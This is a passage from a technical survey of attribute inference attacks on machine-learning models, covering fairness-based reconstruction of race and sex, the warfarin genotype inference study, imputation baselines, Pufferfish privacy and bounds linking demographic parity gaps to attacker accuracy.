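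A limit of this kind defeats the attack on Ruth. Before asking anything, the developers estimate a 10% chance that she is in A, which is the group's overall share. If the total limit is ε = 1, her own entry can raise that estimate to at most 23%, whichever models they choose.

The limit doesn't stop the developers from learning about proxies. They could submit a "model" that approves everyone in one postcode and nobody else, and the reply would tell them roughly how many members of A live there. Hamman and colleagues distinguish leaking an attribute, which can happen when a compliance team consults the race data to answer a question, from inferring it, as anyone can do by guessing a customer's sex from working hours. They consider it debatable whether such guessing would break the law, and ask what someone could achieve by combining leaks with inference.

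### When an outsider knows only that the model is fair

*Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who guesses people's groups from ordinary features, then improves the guesses by using the fact that the model is fair.

They also describe an earlier attack, by Hui Hu and Chao Lan (2020), that needs only yes-or-no answers. A lender trains a model in rounds, and in each round a third party with the race data tells the lender whether the model is fair. The lender then looks for a way to assign people to groups that fits all the answers.

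Such answers can also reveal an individual's group. Suppose the permitted gap is 5 points, and a model with a gap of 5.5 points in favour of B fails the test. If the lender approves one more customer and the model then passes, that customer must be in A, because approving a member of B would have widened the gap. By trying each refused customer in turn, the lender can find every member of A among them.

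The attacker in Ferry and colleagues' own work gets only one such answer, about the finished model, and wants to learn which groups the people in its training data belong to. A company may have to meet a public standard, such as the US employment regulator's "80 percent rule" for hiring rates, or it may publish proof that its model is fair. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) presents a cryptographic audit in which a company proves that its model's demographic parity gap is below a set limit.

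The attacker also knows everything about the training set except the sensitive attribute, and has data on other people from the same population, including their sensitive attributes. The attacker uses this second dataset to train a program that guesses each person's group and gives a confidence score.

The correction step changes these guesses until the model looks as fair as the company says it is. Suppose a lender's model approves 600 of 1,000 customers, and the attacker knows it approves 60% of each group. The initial guesses put 300 people in A, including 120 the model approved, and 700 in B, including 480 it approved. If these guesses were right, the approval rates would be 40% and 69%, so some of the guesses must be wrong. If the attacker moves 100 refused customers from A to B, A has 120 approvals among 200 people and B has 480 among 800, which is 60% in each. The attacker could also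 move 150 approved customers from B to A, but if all the guesses are equally uncertain, moving 100 is the smallest correction.

In practice, some guesses are more certain than others, so the method looks for the changes to the guesses that have the lowest total confidence score and bring each guessed group's approval rate within γ of the overall rate. There are only four kinds of change, because a person can move from A to B or from B to A, and the model has either approved or refused them. Within each kind, it is always best to change the least confident guesses first. A solver therefore only has to decide how many changes of each kind to make, which took less than a second on average, even for tens of thousands of people.

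The correction helps because the initial guesses tend to exaggerate the differences between groups. For instance, if people in A usually have lower incomes, a guessing program will put too many low-income people in A, and the model tends to refuse low-income people.

### How much the correction gains

Ferry and colleagues used three data sets of US census records. The Adult data set had 45,222 people, with sex as the sensitive attribute. A data set on public health insurance in Texas had 98,928 people, and the attacker tried to tell the youngest quarter from everyone else. A data set on incomes in Texas had 135,924 people, with race recorded as white or other. They used a third of each data set to train the fair model, gave a third to the attacker and kept a third for testing the model. They repeated each experiment 100 times with different splits.

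The experiments used the two fairness methods that Jagielski and colleagues had earlier adapted for differential privacy: the game during training and the adjustment after training. The table shows the share of people whose group the attacker guessed correctly when the company adjusted its model after training to meet one of four fairness measures.

| Data set and attribute | Initial guess | Equal approval rates | Equal false positive rates | Equal true positive rates | Equalized odds |
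|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 80.8% | 85.1% | 84.3% | 81.0% | 83.9% |
| Texas insurance, age | 86.1% | 87.4% | 86.4% | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| Texas incomes, race | 69.0% | 75.6% | 73.6% | 69.3% | 73.7% |

("Approval" here means a positive prediction, such as a high income.)

The largest gain, 6.6 points, means about 3,000 more correct guesses among the roughly 45,000 people in the training set. Equal true positive rates helped least because they concern only people with a positive outcome, who were a minority in these data. With the game-based method, Ferry and colleagues varied the permitted gap from 0 to 20 points and found that stricter fairness limits gave larger gains, up to about 6 points.

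To test whether the initial guesser was simply too weak, the researchers also built one that used the model's predictions as well as the ordinary features. On the Texas income data with equal approval rates, it started at 71.5%, and the correction still raised it to 76.4%. In most other cases, adding the predictions made little difference to the initial guesses. The correction step had the same data as this guesser, but it also used what fairness implied about them.

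These figures are plain accuracy, not balanced accuracy, so they can overstate an attack's success. Guessing that nobody belongs to the youngest quarter would be right about 75% of the time. Most people in the Texas income data are white, so 76% accuracy on race doesn't show that the attacker can reliably identify the people who aren't.

### Hiding the fairness claim or making it private

A company might try to protect people by not announcing which fairness standard its model meets. Ferry and colleagues tested this defense with an attacker who measured the model's fairness gaps on the second set of people and assumed that the smallest one was the company's target. When the target was equal approval rates, this guess was right in 80% to 100% of runs, and the attack's accuracy on the Texas income data was 74.3%, compared with 75.6% when the attacker knew the standard.

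The attacker was sometimes more accurate after guessing the wrong fairness measure. On the Adult data, when the target was equal true positive rates, the attacker usually guessed equal false positive rates. These were also nearly equal and applied to more people, so accuracy rose to 82.9%, compared with 81.0% when the attacker knew the true target. The correction also helped when the company had only removed correlations with the sensitive attribute from its training data, without targeting a particular measure, although the gains from features alone were at most about 2 points.

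They didn't test differential privacy, but argued that it can't stop the correction, which relies on a fact about whole groups. The results without an announcement support this, because there the attacker learned how fair the model was from people outside the training set. The company could therefore have deleted any one person from its data with almost no effect on the attack.

Suppose a regulator certified the lender's model using attribute-level differential privacy with ε = 0.1, and the attacker's other evidence put the chance that Ruth is in A at 60%. Her own entry in the race column could raise this to at most 62%. The correction could still move her from A to B because the attacker had guessed that too many refused customers were in A, but that would happen whatever her entry was, and the correction might be wrong about her. The compliance team's exact replies are more dangerous for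 her because they reveal her own entry, even if it contradicts what the developers would have guessed from her other data. Noise and a limit on questions can prevent this.

### Seeing a model before and after it becomes fair

Later studies have found that a fair model can reveal less than an unfair one. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) reports that training a model to satisfy equalized odds makes it harder for outsiders to infer the make-up of its training data, such as the ratio of men to women. The paper also proves a bound that links the attacker's advantage to the remaining unfairness. These results concern proportions in the data, not any one person's group. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) still treats the effect of common fairness methods on privacy leakage as an open question.

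Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, trained networks on photographs of faces, with nine times as many pictures of one sex as of the other, and then made the networks fairer. They tested whether an attacker could tell an individual's sex from a network's scores for another question, such as whether the person was smiling. The test data were balanced, so chance accuracy was about 50%.

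| Photographs | Scores from the unfair model | Scores from the fair model | Scores from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 56.5% | 47.5% | 75.2% |
| UTKFace | 66.0% | 57.0% | 77.3% |
| FairFace | 51.9% | 49.6% | 53.4% |

The fair model's scores alone revealed less about people's sex than the unfair model's, but on two of the three data sets, the two sets of scores together revealed far more than either alone. Making the model fairer tended to lower the scores of the larger group and raise those of the smaller one, so the change in a person's score was a clue to their sex. An outsider could get both sets of scores by recording a company's answers over time, or by reporting a bias and waiting for the company to correct it.

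Tian and colleagues suggest that companies withhold the old model's scores, round the scores or publish only the final decisions. None of this helps if the person guessing customers' groups works for the lender, which has both models and can score every customer with each.

They also trained the CelebA networks with DP-SGD at ε = 0.85. The accuracy of the attack that uses both models fell from 75.2% to 57.3%, but the networks also became less accurate at their own task. Differential privacy doesn't guarantee such a drop, because it isn't designed to hide population patterns, such as a shift that affects all women's scores in the same way.

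## Inferring patients' genes from a warfarin dosing model

Warfarin is a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, affect how a patient responds to the drug, so researchers have built models that recommend a dose from a patient's genes, age, weight and medical history. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) asked whether an outsider could use such a model to infer a patient's genes from her dose.

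The researchers used records that an international consortium had collected at 21 sites in nine countries. These records were public and contained no names, but they resembled data that hospitals keep private. They trained a linear regression model on 2,644 patients and set aside 853 others.

The attacker in this study has the model and knows how large its errors usually are. The attacker also knows how common each gene variant and each other characteristic is among the patients. For the patient under attack, the attacker knows her age, race, height and weight, and the dose that finally suited her. The attacker lists every combination of missing characteristics she might have, runs the model on each, and gives each combination x the weight

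(probability of the error y − f(x)) × p₁(x₁) × p₂(x₂) × …,

where y is her real dose, f(x) is the model's recommendation and each p is the frequency of one characteristic. Adding up the weights for each gene variant shows which is the most likely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker knows all of the model's inputs for a patient except her VKORC1 variant. Among all patients, 36% are A/A, 34% are A/G and 30% are G/G. Given her other inputs, the model recommends 22 mg a week if she is A/A, 32 mg if A/G and 42 mg if G/G, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 mg. Learning that she takes 24 mg a week raises the attacker's estimate of the probability that she is A/A from 36% to 60%, and lowers the estimate for G/G from 30% to 4%.

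In the real data, the attack guessed the VKORC1 variant correctly about 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. For CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than always guessing the most common variant, which was right 75% of the time. A linear model trained specifically to predict CYP2C9 did no better, so including a gene among a model's inputs does not always expose it.

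### What the noise would have done to patients

Fredrikson and colleagues then trained differentially private versions of the model, protecting each patient's whole record. Their method adds Laplace noise to the coefficients of the function that the regression minimises. They built 100 models at each of five values of ε, from 0.25 to 100.

At ε = 1, the attack on VKORC1 was only about 5 points more accurate than guessing the most common variant. At ε = 20, it was nearly as accurate as it was without differential privacy. The risk also depended on the private method used, since a second method, which releases an artificial table of patients, exposed VKORC1 more than private regression did at every ε tested.

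To see how the noise would affect treatment, the researchers simulated a 90-day clinical trial using a published model of how the body responds to warfarin. One group of simulated patients started on the standard 10 mg a day, another on doses from the ordinary genetic model, and a third on doses from a private one. Blood tests then guided dose changes, which followed the same rules in all three groups after the first week.

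Poor dosing in the first week was enough to harm patients. At ε = 5 and below, private regression led to more strokes, bleeding and deaths than the standard dose, raising the risk by up to 26%. The standard dose uses no genetic data, so at these settings patients would have been safer and had more privacy without the model. At ε = 20 and above, private regression seemed to reduce strokes and deaths, but it barely hindered the attack.

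Small values of ε probably reduced the attack's accuracy by blurring the relationship between genes and dose, which the model also needs to predict doses well. The attack became less accurate even on patients outside the training data, whom the privacy guarantee doesn't cover. These results come from 2014 methods and a fairly small data set. *Approximating Functions with Approximate Privacy for Applications in Signal Estimation and Learning* later presented a private regression method that it describes as more effective on the consortium's data.

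### Privacy breach or biology

Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that warfarin models threaten patients' genetic privacy. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, argued against this view in a 2016 blog post. He distinguished "secrets about you" from "secrets from you", and Tschantz and colleagues explain that differential privacy protects only the second kind, the data that a person supplies. A patient's VKORC1 variant is a secret about her. Its relationship to her dose comes from how the drug works in the body, and researchers can discover it from other people's data. If she had never joined the study, the attacker could still have guessed her variant from her dose.

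The 2014 results largely support McSherry. The attack was only 3 points more accurate on patients in the training data than on the others. So of the 22 points it gained over guessing the most common variant, about 19 did not depend on whether the patient's record was in the data. In *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, Francis and Wagner (2024) argue that a data set can't leak the secrets of someone who isn't in it, so an attack's success on people outside the data is the right baseline. They call the remaining 3 points negligible and conclude that the attack revealed no real vulnerability.

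That goes a little too far, because the difference persisted when Fredrikson and colleagues split the patients in 100 other ways. The model did reveal something about its own patients, and a small average difference can hide a large risk for a few people. But this is the part of the problem that differential privacy is designed to limit, and at ε = 1 the difference disappeared.

The dispute returned in 2021, when researchers reported that they could predict the race of 5.8 million North Carolina voters as accurately from differentially private census figures as from the older ones. They used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from surname and place of residence, and took the result as a sign that the new figures might not protect everyone's privacy. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) replied that the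 figures had worked as intended. Like Kasiviswanathan and Smith, they use the example of a smoker, whose high risk of cancer anyone can infer from studies completed before he was born. They write that to call this a violation of his privacy is "to define science to be a privacy attack".

Two of the ten signatories, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, had proved that no useful release can prevent all such inferences. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it. Dwork's 2006 paper containing the proof gives the example of someone who knows only that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That person can work out Gross's height from a table of average heights, even though she isn't in the table.

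The general proof uses encryption. A useful release must contain something the attacker couldn't have predicted, such as an average. Someone who knows both that average and a person's secret could encrypt the secret, using the average as the key, and give the attacker the encrypted message. The attacker can decrypt it only after the release reveals the average.

This theorem rules out a perfect guarantee, but inferences can still do harm, and a hospital can keep a particular model private if it decides the model reveals too much. Graham Cormode argued in 2011 that a model that makes guesses about a person more accurate is a privacy risk whether or not she contributed data. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, cite him and add that the cause makes no difference to someone whom the guess harms. The cause does affect what she can do, because she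 can withhold her own record if the risk comes from it, but only limits on the model or on what it reveals can help her if the risk comes from the population pattern.

### Could the attacker have guessed without the model?

Jayaraman and Evans tested how much a model adds to what an attacker could already infer. They compared imputation with attacks that use the model. In imputation, the attacker guesses the missing attribute without seeing the model, using a person's other features and a sample of similar people. If imputation works equally well, releasing the model hasn't helped this attacker infer the attribute.

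The warfarin study compared its attack with a regression trained directly to predict VKORC1 from the consortium's data. The regression was about 5 points more accurate, but an attacker would have needed the genetic data of many other patients to build it, while the attack needed only the model and some published statistics.

Jayaraman and Evans used two larger data sets. Texas-100X has 925,128 hospital records, and the model predicted which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The attacker tried to find Hispanic patients, about 28% of the total. Census19 has about 1.7 million US census records from 2019, and the model predicted whether someone earned more than $90,000. The attacker tried to find Asian people, about 6% of the total. Each model was a small neural network trained on 50,000 people's records. The attacker was given 10,000 of these 50,000 people and had to pick the 100 most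 likely to belong to the target group.

They tested black-box attackers, who can only send the model inputs and see its outputs, and white-box attackers, who can also look inside the network. The white-box attack takes people whose ethnicity the attacker knows, enters all of them as Hispanic, and records how strongly each artificial neuron responds. It finds the ten neurons that respond more to people who really are Hispanic than to the rest, then uses those neurons to score everyone else.

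The table shows the share of the 100 picks that were right when the attacker had the complete records of 5,000, 500 or 50 other people. The last row is for models trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

| Method | Texas: 5,000 | 500 | 50 | Census: 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% | 91% | 25% | 55% |
| Black-box attack plus imputation | 60% | 42% | 33% | 89% | 27% | 60% |
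| White-box attack | 49% | 52% | 47% | 85% | 82% | 67% |
| White-box attack, private model | 49% | 48% | 46% | 88% | 85% | 76% |

With 5,000 outside records, the attacker gained almost nothing from the model. The black-box attack without imputation did no better than picking people at random. In a separate test, several earlier black-box attacks often did worse than always guessing the most common value. One of these attacks had previously outperformed the method of Fredrikson and colleagues.

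An attacker with less outside data could learn a lot by looking inside the model. With 500 census records, imputation found 25 Asian people in 100 picks, while the white-box attack found 82. In Texas, when the attacker had 5,000 records from small hospitals, where fewer patients were Hispanic, the white-box attack did better than imputation by only 5 points.

Differential privacy did not remove this advantage. In Texas, the model's accuracy in predicting new patients' surgical procedures fell from 46% to 30%, but the white-box attack worked about as well as before. On the census data, the attack became slightly more accurate because the ten neurons' responses had become more strongly correlated with being Asian, perhaps by chance.

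The formal guarantee still held. Against the private Texas model, the white-box attack was correct about 49% of the time for people in the training data and 48% for people outside it. Differential privacy limits the gap between these two numbers but not how high they can be.

Removing exposed people from the data didn't work well either. In each run, Jayaraman and Evans found about 39 Hispanic patients whom the white-box attack confidently identified but imputation would have missed. After they deleted these patients' records and retrained the model, about 23 of the patients were still exposed, and about 11 others were newly exposed.

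A lender has white-box access to its own model. To repeat this attack, it would also need to know the race of some people, perhaps as few as 50. But these models took ethnicity or race as an input, which a lending model normally wouldn't, so the figures may overstate what a lender could learn this way.

### Choosing the right baseline

Imputation works better when the attacker's sample closely matches the training data. Kabir and colleagues tested this on the Adult census data, using a sensitive attribute that 52% of people in the training data had. Two black-box attacks predicted it correctly about 70% of the time. Imputation was right 74% of the time with a well-matched sample, but only 65% with a poorly matched one. When 10% or 20% of the people in the attacker's sample had the attribute, imputation did worse than the attacks no matter how large the sample was.

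They also showed how an attacker can find the most exposed people without a sample. The attacker enters the same person twice, changing only the sensitive attribute, and measures how much the model's confidence changes. In groups with large changes, the attribute tends to be closely linked to the outcome, and these groups are easier to attack. Targeting the most exposed occupations, about a tenth of the people in the Adult data, raised the attack's accuracy from 70% to about 82%. The accuracy of imputation with a poorly matched sample stayed at 65%.

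Kabir and colleagues conclude that the baseline should be realistic imputation with imperfect data. This is sensible for a hospital deciding whether to release a model, because it measures what the release would add to an outsider's knowledge. But it can't show whether the model exposes the records of the people in its training data. Francis and Wagner propose a comparison with people outside the training data, which is better for that purpose.

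The choice of baseline also changed the assessment of a well-known attack on the US census. The Census Bureau had tried to reconstruct people's answers from its own published 2010 tables, and it adopted differential privacy partly because of this attack. According to Francis and Wagner, when the attacker had perfect data on names, addresses, ages and sexes, the guesses about race and ethnicity were right 75% of the time and covered 64% of people. But Francis later found that assigning everyone the majority race and ethnicity of their census block was also right 75% of the time, and covered 98% of people. The Bureau then built a stricter test that looked at people who differed from the majority on their block. With perfect data, the new attack was right 95% of the time for a group of about 3.3 million people, or 1% of the population. This is far better than a statistical guess, so the 2010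 tables exposed some people's own answers.

Other researchers have designed tests in which imputation can't help. In *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (2023), the tester replaces one person's secret attribute with a random value before generating the synthetic data. Population patterns can't predict that value, so an attacker can beat chance only if the released data reveal something about that person's record. *QueryCheetah* (2024) uses the same idea to test attacks on databases that answer statistical questions. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) instead trains a second model with the same settings on different people's data, and counts only the attack's extra success against the first model as a sign of memorisation.

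*Robust Privacy* (2026) applies a different defence when the model makes a prediction. It tries to keep the output the same across a range of possible values of the sensitive attribute, so that anyone who sees the output can't tell which of those values is true. This might suit a decision that shouldn't depend on the attribute, but it would suit warfarin dosing less well because the recommended dose has to change with the patient's genes.

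### Definitions that take correlation into account

Looking for stronger guarantees, Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proved in 2011 that no method can offer both privacy and useful results without assumptions about how the data were generated. They called this a "no free lunch" theorem. To show what is lost by avoiding assumptions, they defined free-lunch privacy, which requires the inequality in differential privacy to hold for any two tables, not only for two that differ in one person's data.

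Free-lunch privacy hides every correlation because it limits what a reader can learn about anything in the data. Suppose a hospital wants to publish whether all of its patients have a certain gene variant or none of them do. At ε = 1, a reader can tell these two cases apart correctly at most 73% of the time, however many patients there are.

Their next proposal, Pufferfish, published in 2012, makes the assumptions explicit. Whoever releases the data has to choose which secrets to protect, which pairs of secrets an attacker must not be able to tell apart, and a set of scenarios. Each scenario θ is a probability distribution that describes how the data might have arisen, and so what an attacker might believe. An algorithm M satisfies Pufferfish privacy if, for every output o, every chosen pair of secrets s and s′, and every scenario θ in which both are possible,

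Pr[M(D) = o | s, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D) = o | s′, θ],

and the same holds with s and s′ exchanged. Here the probabilities come from both the algorithm's randomness and the uncertainty about the data. The guarantee therefore limits how far the output can shift an attacker's odds between the two secrets, as long as one of the scenarios matches the attacker's beliefs. Ordinary differential privacy is the special case in which the scenarios include every distribution where people's records are independent.

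Pufferfish can protect households like the one described earlier, whose four members all belong to the same group. If the regulator's scenarios include this link and treat households as independent, the Laplace noise on a count needs a scale of 4/ε instead of 1/ε. The regulator has to know about such links in advance, because Pufferfish guarantees nothing for scenarios left off the list. The total privacy loss from repeated releases is also harder to track, since the values of ε don't generally add up as they do in differential privacy.

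Protecting people from scientific discoveries would require giving up much more. Suppose one scenario includes an attacker who knows that a patient takes a low dose of warfarin, but thinks it equally likely that low doses go with A/A or with G/G. The attacker would learn a lot about her genes from a study that settled the question. At ε = 0.1, Pufferfish would let the attacker's estimate rise only from 50% to 52.5%, so nobody could publish a clear answer. In their later paper on the census, Kifer and colleagues themselves say it is problematic to compare beliefs before and after a release, because by that standard even the finding that smoking causes cancer violates privacy.

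In 2020, Wanrong Zhang, Olga Ohrimenko and Rachel Cummings used Pufferfish to define attribute privacy, which protects a fact about a whole data set, such as a hospital's death rate. One version covers a summary of the actual records, and another covers the population they came from. Attribute-level differential privacy, despite its similar name, protects one person's entry.

The amount of noise needed depends on how closely the published result is related to the protected fact. Suppose a hospital with 1,000 warfarin patients wants to publish their average weekly dose without revealing whether 30% or 50% of them are A/A. If A/A patients take 12 mg less than the others on average, the average dose differs by 2.4 mg between the two possibilities, and the hospital needs Laplace noise with a scale of about 2.4/ε. A scale of 0.1/ε would be enough to protect each patient's own dose with ordinary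 differential privacy if doses lie between 0 and 100 mg.

Attribute privacy doesn't necessarily protect individual patients better, despite this extra noise. If the hospital published a named patient's VKORC1 variant, readers would learn little about the other 999. She would be A/A with probability 30% in one case and 50% in the other. These probabilities differ by a factor of less than e, so publishing whether she is A/A would satisfy attribute privacy at ε = 1.

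## Guessing race or sex from a model's predictions

Most of the attackers described so far knew a good deal about the person whose attribute they were guessing. A landlord who hears that a bank refused a prospective tenant a loan knows only the decision. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, worked out exactly how well such an outsider can guess someone's race or sex. For a yes/no decision and an attribute with two values, the best possible balanced accuracy is

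½ × (1 + demographic parity gap).

Suppose the model approves a share a of group A and a share b of group B. An attacker who sees only the decision has four deterministic rules for guessing the group. Two of them always guess the same group, so they are right about everyone in that group and nobody in the other, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. The third rule guesses A for people the model refused and B for people it approved. It is right about a share 1 − a of group A and a share b of group B, which averages to ½(1 − a + b). The fourth rule does the opposite and averages ½(1 + a − b). The better of these last two has a balanced accuracy of ½(1 + |a − b|), where |a − b| is the demographic parity gap. Choosing among the four rules at random averages their accuracies, so it can't do better than the best one.

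This holds for any model and any population, so an auditor who has measured the gap doesn't need to run the attack. With a gap of 0.2, the attack can reach a balanced accuracy of 60%. With the 8-point gap in the earlier table of 1,000 customers, it can reach 54%.

When an attacker's balanced accuracy is 60%, a particular guess can be much less than 60% likely to be right. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 10% of them from a minority, and approves 40% of the minority and 60% of the majority. It refuses 60 of the 100 minority applicants and 360 of the 900 others. A refusal therefore raises the chance that an applicant belongs to the minority only from 10% to 14% (60 of 420). If an attacker guessed "minority" after every refusal, six out of seven of those guesses would be wrong. Guessing "majority" for everyone, whatever the decision, would be right 90% of the time. The decision is more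 useful to someone who wants a list with a higher share of minority members than the applicant pool.

### A perfectly private rule that gives people away

In the example with two postcodes, 250 of the 300 members of group A live in postcode 1, and 450 of the 700 members of group B live in postcode 2. Suppose the lender approves everyone in postcode 2 and nobody in postcode 1. This rule uses no training data, so it satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0, the strongest possible guarantee. But it approves 17% of group A and 64% of group B, a gap of 0.48, and an outsider who sees only the decisions can guess people's groups with a balanced accuracy of 74%. When Ruth is refused, the outsider's estimate of the probability that she belongs to A rises from 30% to 50%.

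Differential privacy limits what the training data can add to such a guess (in this case, nothing), while demographic parity limits what the predictions reveal. A model can have either property without the other. For example, the lender could publish a model with no gap, whose predictions reveal nothing about race, and still expose its customers' races by attaching a list of them. Differential privacy also protects only the people whose records are in the data, while the gap matters to anyone about whom the model makes a prediction.

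Aalmoes and colleagues call resistance to this kind of guessing "attribute privacy". It is unrelated to the Pufferfish definition of the same name.

### Why equalized odds is not enough

Equalized odds allows a gap in approval rates if the groups' base rates (the shares of people who would repay) differ, as the earlier table of 1,000 customers showed. Suppose a classifier approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, in both groups. If 60% of one group would repay, its approval rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. If 30% of the other group would repay, its approval rate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%. The classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly, but the gap is 0.18, so someone guessing a person's group from the decision can reach a balanced accuracy of 59%.

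In general, the gap under equalized odds is

(true positive rate − false positive rate) × difference in base rates.

A more accurate classifier therefore reveals more. In this example, a perfect classifier would have a gap of 30 points, which would allow a balanced accuracy of 65%. Aalmoes and colleagues prove that under equalized odds the attacker does no better than chance only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are unrelated to the outcomes. The base rates differed in all the data they checked, and a model whose predictions were unrelated to the outcomes would be useless.

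### Scores, several decisions and outside knowledge

Many models produce a score, and the lender approves everyone above a cut-off. Anyone who has the score and the cut-off can work out the decision, so the score reveals at least as much. It can reveal a lot more, as in this invented example:

| Score | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low (refused) | 50% | 50% |
| Middle (approved) | 40% | 10% |
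| High (approved) | 10% | 40% |

The lender approves half of each group, so its decisions reveal nothing about which group an applicant belongs to. But someone who sees the scores can guess B for people with high scores and A for everyone else. This guess is correct for 90% of group A and 40% of group B, a balanced accuracy of 65%.

The formula for scores is the one for decisions with the gap replaced by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two groups in the share of people whose scores fall in any given set. In the table, this distance is 0.3, the difference for middle scores. Aalmoes and colleagues prove that the attacker can do no better than chance only if the distance is zero, which requires the scores to have the same distribution in both groups.

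Earlier work on fair neural networks contained part of this result. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) considers an adversary who tries to guess people's groups from the processed data that a classifier receives. The adversary's best score, suitably scaled, is at least as large as the demographic parity gap of any classifier that uses the same data, because the adversary could copy or reverse the classifier's answers. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) use the general principle behind this result, which is that processing data can't add information about which group someone belongs to.

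The theorem covers one decision, and several can reveal more. Suppose five lenders each approve 40% of group A and 60% of group B, and their decisions are independent within each group. Someone who sees all five decisions and guesses group B when most are approvals, and group A otherwise, has a balanced accuracy of 68%, compared with 60% from one decision. Real lenders use similar credit files, so the gain would usually be smaller.

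Two models can reveal everyone's group even when each has a gap of zero. If the first approves half of each group, and the second gives the same answer for everyone in A and the opposite answer for everyone in B, then comparing the two answers identifies each person's group. This is an extreme version of Tian and colleagues' attack, which compared a model's scores before and after it became fair.

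Outside knowledge matters too. Suppose the lender's model approves the following numbers of people in the two postcodes:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode 1 | 100 of 250 | 200 of 250 |
| Postcode 2 | 50 of 50 | 150 of 450 |
| Total | 150 of 300 | 350 of 700 |

The model approves half of each group, so the gap in approval rates is zero. But of the 200 people it refuses in postcode 1, 150 belong to A. An outsider who knows these patterns and knows that Ruth lives there would estimate a 50% chance that she belongs to A. Learning that the lender refused her would raise that estimate to 75%.

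The lender itself has every feature the model uses and can calculate the prediction from them, so it learns nothing new about Ruth from the prediction. A fair model doesn't stop the lender from guessing her race directly from those features (imputation). Guessing race from postcode alone still has a balanced accuracy of 74%.

### Which attributes leaked in experiments

Aalmoes and colleagues tested the attack on four data sets. The first contained 30,940 US census records from 1994, and the model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. The second, COMPAS, covered 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, and the model predicted who would reoffend. The third, a health survey called MEPS, covered 15,830 patients, and the model predicted who would use medical services heavily. The fourth contained 8,212 photographs of faces, and the model predicted whether the person was over 35.

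The models were small neural networks that did not take race or sex as an input. The researchers trained each on 80% of the data and split the rest between building the attack and testing it. None of the people targeted by the attack were in the model's training data, so the guarantee of differential privacy would not have covered them.

An attacker's program usually guesses whichever race seems more than 50% likely. About 90% of the people in the census data were white, so such a program calls almost everyone white, and its balanced accuracy was 50%. The researchers raised the balanced accuracy to 61% by moving the threshold to balance the two kinds of error. The table shows the balanced accuracy of their attacks, averaged over ten runs.

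| Data | Attribute | From decisions | From scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Race | 56% | 61% |
| | Sex | 58% | 68% |
| COMPAS | Race | 62% | 62% |
| | Sex | 57% | 57% |
| MEPS | Race | 53% | 60% |
| | Sex | 55% | 62% |
| Faces | Race | 61% | 61% |
| | Sex | 78% | 79% |

The result for race on the face data varied by about 10 points between runs, so it is weak evidence that race leaked. Sex leaked by far the most, also on the face data. By the theorem, 78% implies a gap of 56 points, so the network classified a much larger share of the men than of the women as over 35. The men in these photographs were probably older on average.

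The attributes most closely related to what the model predicts leak the most. Zhao and Gordon report that 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women in the census data had high incomes, so a model that predicts income well will predict high incomes more often for men, even if sex is not an input. Their network had a demographic parity gap of 18.9 points between the sexes. By the theorem, this gap corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 59% in guessing sex, close to the 58% that Aalmoes and colleagues measured with a different network.

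The base-rate differences that Aalmoes and colleagues list fit this explanation less well. For the census data, they list 20 points for race and 13 for sex, although sex leaked more. These two entries are probably swapped, since Zhao and Gordon's figures give 20 points for sex. For COMPAS, the list gives 5 points for race and 27 for sex, although race leaked more. Either those entries are also wrong or the network exaggerated the racial difference in the data.

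### Training for parity, and its price

The researchers then trained fair versions of the networks in two ways. One was the game between a Learner and an Auditor that Jagielski and colleagues had adapted for differential privacy, with demographic parity as the goal. The other was adversarial debiasing, in which a second network learns to predict people's race or sex from the first network's scores, and the first network learns to make those predictions inaccurate.

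Both methods brought the attacks' accuracy close to 50% on all four data sets. The accuracy of the attack on decisions matched the theorem's prediction, except that it sometimes fell slightly below 50% when a rule that worked on the attacker's own data failed on new people. The protection also held when the researchers trained a model on census data from Alabama and gave the attacker data from other states.

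The same researchers were less positive in an earlier preprint, *DIKAIOS* (2022). They found that the protection from fairness training varied greatly with each group's share of the data, and they called this unpredictability an important limitation. A simple check for decisions, based on the theorem, is to measure the gap on people outside the training data. If the gap is still 10 points after fairness training, an outsider can reach 55%, whatever method the lender used.

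Fairness training also may not protect everyone equally. Kabir and colleagues tested a defence against attribute inference that was based on fairness constraints, and found that it did not equalise the risk between groups.

The game-based method reduced the accuracy of the models by 15% on the census data and 5% on the health survey. Aalmoes and colleagues describe this as the ordinary cost of fairness, with no further charge for privacy. Part of it is unavoidable in general. Zhao and Gordon proved that, for any classifier,

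error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ difference in base rates − demographic parity gap.

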